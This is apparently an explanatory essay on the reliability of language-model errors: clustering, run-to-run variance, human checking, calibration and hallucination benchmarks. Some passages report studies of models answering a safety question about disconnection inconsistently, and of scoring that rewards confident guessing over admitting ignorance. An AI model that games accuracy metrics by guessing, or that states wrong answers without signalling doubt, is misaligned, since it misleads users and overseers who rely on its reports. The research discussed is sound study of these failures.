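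Both findings can be true because accuracy can fall as questions get harder without starting at 100% on the easiest ones. Suppose half of a user's questions are easy and half are hard. Model X gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Model Y gets 90% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones. Y is more accurate overall, at 75% to X's 50%. But a user who asks only easy questions will see no errors from X and one wrong answer in ten from Y. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to X's sharp cut-off and found that larger models and those with more training to follow instructions were no closer.

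The researchers suggest that developers' priorities may be responsible for these mistakes. Developers have added harder material to the training data to raise benchmark scores, and have trained models to avoid hedging. Models without that further training often failed to give a usable answer. Models with it more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and they did not reliably decline more often as questions got harder.

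In a second study, people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They could recognise hard questions, but they rejected answers to them no more often than answers to easy ones, and they frequently accepted wrong answers to hard questions. A checker would have to be stricter with hard questions to make up for the model's higher error rate on them. The chance that a wrong answer gets through is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker misses. If a model gets 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and the checker misses 40% of errors on both, then 4% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones end with an uncaught error.

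Participants checked answers well only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. An anagram can be hard to solve but easy to check, since anyone can confirm in a few seconds that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq". For a supervisor, the difficulty of checking an answer may therefore matter more than the difficulty of the question. Experts might have caught more errors than these participants.

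The models in this study date from 2020 to 2023, and none used external tools or the elaborate reasoning that is now common. A model that can run code should be able to add 3,913 and 92. In some fields, the remaining errors are now mostly on demanding questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that five recent models were close to perfect. Most of their errors were on questions that required Bayesian reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. Clinicians also find statistics hard, so these errors would not surprise a supervisor much. But the paired questions show that newer models still get some questions wrong that people find easy, though less often than Zhou and colleagues' study might suggest.

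### What people infer from one answer

Uneven abilities do more harm when people judge a model by a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two hypothetical models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

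Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three kinds. The user realises that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it just the 100 arithmetic questions, and gets no wrong answers. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. A third of its answers are wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

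Vafa and colleagues ran a survey to see how people make such inferences. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. People usually didn't revise their estimates when the two questions were picked at random, so the later stages focused on pairs that were likely to make them do so.

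People's inferences were fairly regular. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict when someone would revise an estimate. Given one case where a person did and one where they didn't, it rated the revision as more likely about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

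When people see a model answer one question correctly, their inferences about what else it can do are often wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked which positions footballers had swapped in one question but failed on another with almost the same wording.

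Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight LLMs. Write y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the probability that a person gives to the answer being right. The score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The score is the average of this over many questions, divided by the highest value that average could have reached. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. With α = 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% confident before using a model, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

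Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. The calculus example proves that this can happen, but the scores are weaker evidence that it does. The gap between GPT-4's and Alpaca's scores is very small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of real people's beliefs.

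The score also leaves out how often each model is wrong. When α is 99, it is almost exactly the average of 1 − b over a model's wrong answers. So people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. If GPT-4 got 30% of questions wrong and Alpaca 60%, GPT-4 would still score slightly worse, although its user would see half as many errors. Part of the gap may also arise because GPT-4 gives more right answers, which raise people's expectations, as a very good human expert's would.

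### Errors that surprise users but not testers

A student who knows the usual order of a mathematics course will not expect the second model in the calculus example to fail at single-variable problems. A tester will expect these failures after trying ten questions of each kind.

How jagged the boundary looks between questions LLMs get right and questions they get wrong depends on the order of the questions. A chart of people's heights is jagged in alphabetical order but smoother in order of shoe size. LLM errors may look jagged because people order questions by how hard they find them, when ordering by some other feature would give a smoother line.

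Li and colleagues found features like this for the car wash question. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The measure was the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a positive number means a preference for walking. A model that understood the problem would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, each model's preference changed with distance in much the same way as when the destination was a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. In each case,

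preference at the car wash ≈ preference at the coffee shop + a roughly constant shift towards driving

Six of the models answered "walk" at short distances because the shift towards driving was too small, and switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance, but only because its initial preference for walking was weak. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, that preference was just 0.9, and the shift of about −2.5 reduced it to −1.6. It therefore reached the right answer through the same kind of calculation that led the other models to wrong ones.

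The same pattern helps predict errors on other questions. In a broader test of 14 models, Li and colleagues sorted hidden constraints into five types. Models were right 61.5% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82–93% for the other four types. Accuracy also rose from 70% to 84% as the researchers weakened the misleading cue. A user who knows this can be wary of any advice about taking something somewhere nearby, whether to a car wash or a tyre shop. A table of error rates by subject would probably not show this cluster, because such errands come up in many subjects.

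Researchers would need many such rules to cover everything people ask. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes a more general method:

1. A set of 18 rubrics defines different demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science.
2. An LLM uses the rubrics to rate how much of each demand a question makes.
3. Researchers compare these ratings with a model's right and wrong answers to build a profile of its abilities.
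4. A separate program, called an assessor, learns to predict from the ratings whether the model will get a new question right. It also uses a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

The Rasch model, which describes human exam results, gives each question a single difficulty. Here each question has a profile of ratings for the different kinds of knowledge and reasoning it requires. A question about an obscure compound may need a lot of chemistry and almost no reasoning, while a logic puzzle may need the reverse. A particular model can therefore be much more likely to fail one of two questions that people find equally hard. Unlike the difficulty scores of Zhou and colleagues, the ratings also don't depend on who took part in a study.

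The paper claims high predictive power for individual questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor. The result on new tasks and benchmarks is more useful, because people often use LLMs for tasks that no benchmark covers. An assessor that worked only on familiar benchmarks might have learned little more than which benchmarks were hard.

*Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on these scales to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. This makes sense only if questions with similar demands tend to get similar results.

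An assessor can still fail to account for a demand that the ratings leave out. In *Scales++*, GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. GPT-4o also got the car wash question wrong in all ten of Wunderlich's runs. If it fails to infer that the car has to be there, it will probably rate the question as undemanding, and an assessor that relies on its ratings will predict a right answer. The errors that surprise people most may therefore also be the hardest for this method to predict.

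Even an assessor that predicts errors well can miss too many of them for the unflagged questions to be safe. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and an assessor flags 20% of all the questions as risky. If the flagged questions contain 70% of the errors, the model will get 35% of them wrong, so the warning is very useful. But the model will also get 3.75% of the unflagged questions wrong, which is too many if a single mistake could kill a patient.

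Even a perfect description of every question would leave some uncertainty about which answers will be wrong. Kimi K2.5 answered "drive" in five of Wunderlich's ten identical runs. An ideal assessor could put the risk of an error at 50% but could not predict from the question which five answers would be wrong.

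## Different answers to the same question

Kimi K2.5 gave mixed answers to the car wash question even though the question was the same each time, so its answers were literally random. Schneier and Sanders's phrase about errors at "seemingly random times" fits this case well, but not the 33 models that were wrong on every run.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar reason that answers vary between runs is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. The draw is only pseudo-random, because a program generates the numbers from a starting value called a seed. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a run can be repeated exactly if the seed, the model, the full input, the sampling settings and the numerical details of the computation all stay the same. Customers of a commercial service rarely control all of these.

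A single different token can change everything after it, because the model computes each later probability from the text so far. In an agent, a system that uses an LLM to choose and carry out actions, a different token can also lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that receives the same message several times. It might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. Agents also vary for reasons outside the model, such as a change to a web page since the last run.

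Setting a model's "temperature" to zero switches off sampling but doesn't remove all the variation in its answers. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100 after rounding, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

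Services process many users' requests together in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting differences in the last digit can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. A user's answer may therefore depend on what other requests arrive at the same moment.

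*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists the number and type of processors and the precision of the arithmetic as further causes of such changes. It adds that some serving software has begun to use methods that make results independent of the batch. These methods make answers more repeatable, but the answers can still be wrong.

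Users add another source of variation when they put the same question in different words.

### Thirty answers to one question

A tester has to ask the same question many times to tell a fixed error from a varying one. Suppose three models each answer a multiple-choice question 30 times, and the right answer is A.

| Model | A (right) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 18 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
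| R | 6 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

P gave the same wrong answer, B, in all 30 runs, so its error appears fixed. However, if P had a 10% chance of giving another answer each time, it would still answer B in all 30 runs about 4% of the time. Q is usually right, and its wrong answers vary. R usually gives the same wrong answer but sometimes gives a different one. A vote among the 30 answers would correct Q's errors but not R's.

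Statisticians describe this difference with two quantities. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. To calculate them, write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1, 0, 0). Q's average answer is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and

bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.22

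The average squared distance between Q's individual answers and its average answer is 0.58, which is the variance. Adding the two gives a total error of 0.80.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), defines "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. For Q this is 0.58 / 0.80, or 72.5%. P has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. R has a bias² of 1.28 and a variance of 0.32, which gives 20%.

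Error-incoherence is a separate measure from error rate. R is wrong 80% of the time and Q 40%, but Q's errors are much more incoherent. A model can therefore become more accurate while its errors become more incoherent.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which would show up as bias. Or it might behave inconsistently and cause something more like an industrial accident, which would show up as variance. They used four main sets of tasks:

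| Test | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer difficult science questions | Multiple choice |
| MMLU | Answer general knowledge questions (100 from each subject) | Multiple choice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 reported problems in software | Automatic tests of the code |
| Model-Written Evals | Answer questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals | Multiple choice and free text |

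The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and collected three answers with each set, so the variation they measured on these two tests comes partly from sampling and partly from changes in the surrounding text. Their main formula for multiple-choice questions differs from the squared distances above, but they found similar patterns with both.

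Across all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the trend. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct. Splitting attempts at the same software task by number of actions showed a similar pattern.

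When models instead had a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore does not always make answers less consistent. A model that happens to reason for longer than usual on a question may behave differently from one given more room to check its work.

Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite options on almost every run of one safety question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data. A tester who asked the question only once would have recorded just one of the two answers.

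#### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made more consistent errors on the easiest group, while error-incoherence on the hardest group stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Results were similar for the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3 showed no such rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

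Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the result for easy questions. The calculation assumes the key is always right, so when the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer 30 times appears to make the same error 30 times. As larger models make fewer real errors on easy questions, these false errors become a larger share of the errors counted.

The paper also reports an experiment in which very small models, with up to 5 million parameters, were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias again fell faster than variance as the models grew. The paper also draws on an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but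 eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about how future AI systems will fail.

#### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, which means combining several answers to one question. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, in which the model gave a probability for every option, and averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. With E answers in a group,

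variance of the average = variance of one answer / E

Averaging eight of Q's answers would cut its variance from 0.58 to about 0.07 and leave its bias unchanged. Its total error would fall from 0.80 to 0.29, and its error-incoherence from 72.5% to 25%. Averaging would not reduce P's error, because P always gives the same wrong answer.

Ensembling is also harder for agents, because a program can't average 32 attempts at deleting a customer's files the way it can average 32 answers to an exam question.

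#### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. But by the paper's measure, a model with almost no errors counts as highly incoherent if the few it makes are inconsistent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the evidence on model size mostly goes against the paper's emphasis. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions as the models grew.

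In one reply, the research team accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and called the relationship with size complex, but defended the link with task length as "extremely robust". Hägele and colleagues have since revised the blog post and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

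*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one could support any of them. Answers with longer reasoning would then vary more because of the question, whatever the model. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule this out.

This criticism matters more for predicting how future AI systems will behave than for checking answers, since checkers should expect more variation after long reasoning whichever explanation is right. The size of the effect in current models is less certain, because the leading models in the study date from 2025.

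### Ten versions of one request

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how small changes to a prompt affect language models. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words for a blog post. For each request, they had an LLM write nine variants: three that reworded it, three that added a harmless extra requirement, and three that changed a detail of the requirement or the task. A model gets credit for a request on their measure, reliable@10, only if it succeeds on the original and all nine variants.

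GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the original requests, but succeeded on all ten versions of a request only 78.4% of the time. It was the most reliable of the 46 models tested. Some variants are slightly harder, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400", so not every failure is an inconsistency. When Dong and colleagues counted only each original and its three rewordings, GPT-5 succeeded on all four 90.4% of the time.

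They also separated the effect of the variants from that of sampling. Four models answered each original request ten times at a temperature of 1, which leaves sampling on. For the variants, the models always chose the most probable token.

| Model | Original request, once | Original request, all ten repeats | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
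| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

All four models failed more often when the request changed slightly than when it stayed the same. A tester who repeats one prompt word for word will therefore miss some of the errors users encounter.

The failures were concentrated on certain requirements. The table below compares each model's average success rate with how often it succeeded on all ten versions.

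| Requirement | GPT-5, average | GPT-5, all ten | Qwen3-32B, average | Qwen3-32B, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write only in capital letters | 80.4% | 44.0% | 69.2% | 12.0% |
| Use the JSON data format | 88.8% | 52.9% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| Keep to a number of words | 96.0% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 40.0% |
| Include a title | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.4% | 89.2% |

Judging by the percentages, only 25 of the original requests asked for capital letters, so Qwen3-32B's 12% represents three requests. The contrast with titles is still too large to plausibly be due to chance. Anyone using Qwen3-32B to write headlines in capitals should check every one, whatever its subject.

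GPT-5's overall score also suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain requests. If it had failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would have succeeded on all ten for about 66% of requests (0.959¹⁰), but the actual figure was 78.4%. The variants were probably harder than the originals on average, which would lower the 66% estimate.

### How varying errors can cluster

Errors can vary between runs and still cluster by topic, as System B's do. In its bad topic, it has a 45.5% chance of getting each question wrong, independently on each run. If a tester asked it the same 100 questions from that topic twice, it would get about 45 wrong each time, but only about 21 would be wrong both times.

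Error-incoherence has a simple meaning when each answer is just right or wrong. For a question that a model gets wrong in a share q_i of its runs, the total error is q_i, bias² is q_i² and the variance is q_i(1 − q_i). Over a whole set of questions,

error-incoherence = 1 − Σ q_i² / Σ q_i

The fraction on the right is the chance that a model that got a question wrong once will get it wrong again. Error-incoherence is therefore the chance that it will get the question right the second time.

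| System | Error-incoherence | Share of errors in the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% |
| B | 59% | 91% |
| C | 0% | 10% |

A's errors are spread across topics just as evenly as C's, but the two have opposite values of error-incoherence. Nearly all of B's errors are in one topic, yet most of them would disappear on a second run. So measuring how much a model's answers vary between runs can't show whether its errors cluster by topic.

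The variation seems to be concentrated in particular cases. Fingerprint examiners changed their minds mostly on particular pairs of prints, and LLMs' errors are less consistent on questions that make them reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues found no strong relationship between the length of reasoning and the questions' subject labels, but different models tended to reason at length about the same questions. These questions could go unnoticed in a table of scores by subject, but a record of how long an earlier model reasoned about each one might help to find them.

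## Whether a model signals that it may be wrong

Errors that are hard to predict would matter less if models gave a warning whenever they were likely to be wrong. Schneier and Sanders argue that LLMs instead give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

A model can signal that it may be wrong in at least three ways. It can express doubt in words, for example by adding "I'm not certain". It can abstain, which means declining to answer. The probabilities it computes for each token may also be lower when its answer is wrong, although chatbot users don't normally see them.

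These signals don't always agree. A model generates the words "I am 90% sure" the same way it generates any other text, so the 90% may not match the probability it gave to the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all wrong. None of the answers expressed doubt, but anyone who asked more than once would have seen the dates differ and had reason to doubt them.

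### Confidence and calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers and puts 80% confidence in each. If it is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, about eight will be right. If only five are right, it is probably overconfident, though ten answers are too few to be sure, since a calibrated model would get five or fewer right about 3% of the time.

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers to check. Suppose four models each get seven out of ten answers right:

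| Model | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 70% in each | 70% in each | Yes |
| K | 100% in five, 40% in two | 40% in each | Yes |
| L | 95% in each | 90% in each | No |
| M | 95% in each | 95% in each | No |

K's confidence narrows the search to five answers, including all three errors. L is badly calibrated, because the answers it is 90% confident in are all wrong, but anyone who has noticed this can identify its errors exactly. J is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Schneier and Sanders's claim is about whether confidence differs between right and wrong answers, so it is true of J and false of L.

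### Probabilities inside the model

In 2022, Kadavath and others reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could partly judge whether their own answers were right. Later evidence suggested that further training after pretraining can damage this ability. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

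Suppose, for example, that a pretrained model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40% on many similar questions, and A is right on 60% of them, so the model is well calibrated. Its developers then train it by rewarding right answers. Choosing A every time earns the reward on 60% of questions, while choosing each option in proportion to its probability earns it on only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

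In tests on several chat models, internal confidence differed between right and wrong answers but was often misleading. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared several signals of error on chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which had already been through further training. One signal was the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Given one right answer and one wrong one, this measure rated the wrong one as more doubtful about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model whether an answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "True", did about as well, at 70%. According to the summary of a talk by Vempala, a co-author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, post-training that penalises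 "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration. That claim is too strong if it means that no useful signal survives.

### How scoring can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of development. Their argument about pretraining starts with an imaginary test, in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that

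rate of false statements ≥ 2 × share of the test it gets wrong − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of plausible false ones. δ measures miscalibration in the sense of Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem, which is about the probability of text. That theorem did not cover questions or answers of "I don't know". For a birthday, there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If a perfectly calibrated model gets 10% of the test wrong, at least 19.5% of its birthday statements will be false.

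Like the earlier theorem, this doesn't make such errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent a fact.

Later training could therefore teach models to decline when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. One declines the other 40 questions and gets 60 right and none wrong. The other guesses and gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy will put the guesser ahead. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

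A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs L and declining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
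| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than declining whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of L, guessing scores better only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, as some human exams do in their instructions.

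The arithmetic is correct, but it shows what would maximise a score, not what developers rewarded in training. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, adds an experiment in which four models were given the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. It then tests a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they aren't. The percentages below are calculated from the scores reported in the paper.

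| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors of every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined about a third of the questions without it. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

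The models also did better when the question stated the rule. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Both could therefore act on some information about their own likely errors, but did so more when told that errors would be penalized. Even then, they were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although under the stated rule it should have answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

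### How often models decline

AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, shows how much models differ in signaling that they may be wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 at its "high" setting and 64% for Grok 4. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1 of the benchmark.

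GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate covers only the questions it didn't get right. It answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, which is 49% of all questions. The table gives similar calculations for other models. Its last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
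| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | At most about 49% | 2–4% | 4% | Unknown |

Argon's accuracy appears as an upper limit because Artificial Analysis highlights only the leading models on each measure. Argon was not among the top three for net score (right answers minus wrong ones). With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would have made the top three if more than about 49% of its answers had been right.

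The two versions use different questions, so 81% and 4% are not strictly comparable. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Questions that a model answers correctly don't count towards its hallucination rate, so removing them should have little effect on the rate. The change in questions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

There is also no steady trend across the industry, and whether a model admits ignorance now depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy in April 2026 but third for net score, because it so rarely declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November 2026, but when it didn't get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of declining.

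A model with a low hallucination rate can also answer fewer questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was at least 19 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. In September 2026, before version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the most accurate.

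Someone reading an answer may learn little from the model's hallucination rate, because they need to know what share of the answers it gives are right. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gave were right about as often. Haiku was much more likely to decline when it didn't know an answer, but it also knew far fewer answers, so more than half of those it gave were still wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were right much more often than either model's.

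The benchmark's prompt also tells models to answer only if they are confident. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. The same models may therefore guess more in ordinary use.

### Disagreement between answers

Another signal comes from asking the same question several times, as with the three birthdays. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy:

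1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in their main experiments).
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. The program measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, if p_j is the share of answers in group j,

semantic entropy = −Σ p_j ln p_j

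If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. Suppose the question is which protein the drug sotorasib targets. If seven answers name the right variant, KRAS G12C, and three name G12D, the result is 0.61. Without step 2, ten differently worded versions of the right answer would give 2.30, the same result as ten answers with different meanings.

Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. That was ten percentage points better than ordinary entropy. The tasks ranged from trivia to life sciences and mathematical word problems. Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the program put these in separate groups although both were right.

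Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times and score 0, as it would for a fact it knows well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the measure only for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the earlier example, where three models each answered a question 30 times, Q was wrong 40% of the time, R 80% and P always. Their semantic entropies would be 1.09, 0.50 and 0, so the measure would rank them in exactly the wrong order.

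The measure would work differently on the three invented systems. If each question has only one tempting wrong answer, System B would score about 0.69 in its bad topic and 0.03 elsewhere, which is a clear warning. System C would score 0 on every question. System A would score about 0.20 on every question, because it is equally likely to get any of them wrong, so a user could not use the measure to decide which ones to check. The measure is most useful when errors vary between runs and are concentrated on certain questions.

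Farquhar and colleagues tested chat models that are now old, but the safeguard in the 2026 experiment relies on the same idea. Its results suggest that disagreement between answers was still a useful signal for the leading models of late 2025. Like the earlier method, the safeguard missed errors when the model's answers agreed with each other. GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to 14% of the questions after judging its two answers to be consistent.

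### False claims in long answers

In a long answer, one error can also lead to others, because the model generates each claim from text that includes its earlier claims. If a model writes that a town hall burned down in 1911, it may then give a consistent account of the rebuilding, even if there was no fire.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined whether small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, signal that they may be wrong. The models wrote long factual answers, and a version of Claude with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). A check based on semantic entropy would therefore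 tend to give its weakest warnings for most of the unsupported claims.

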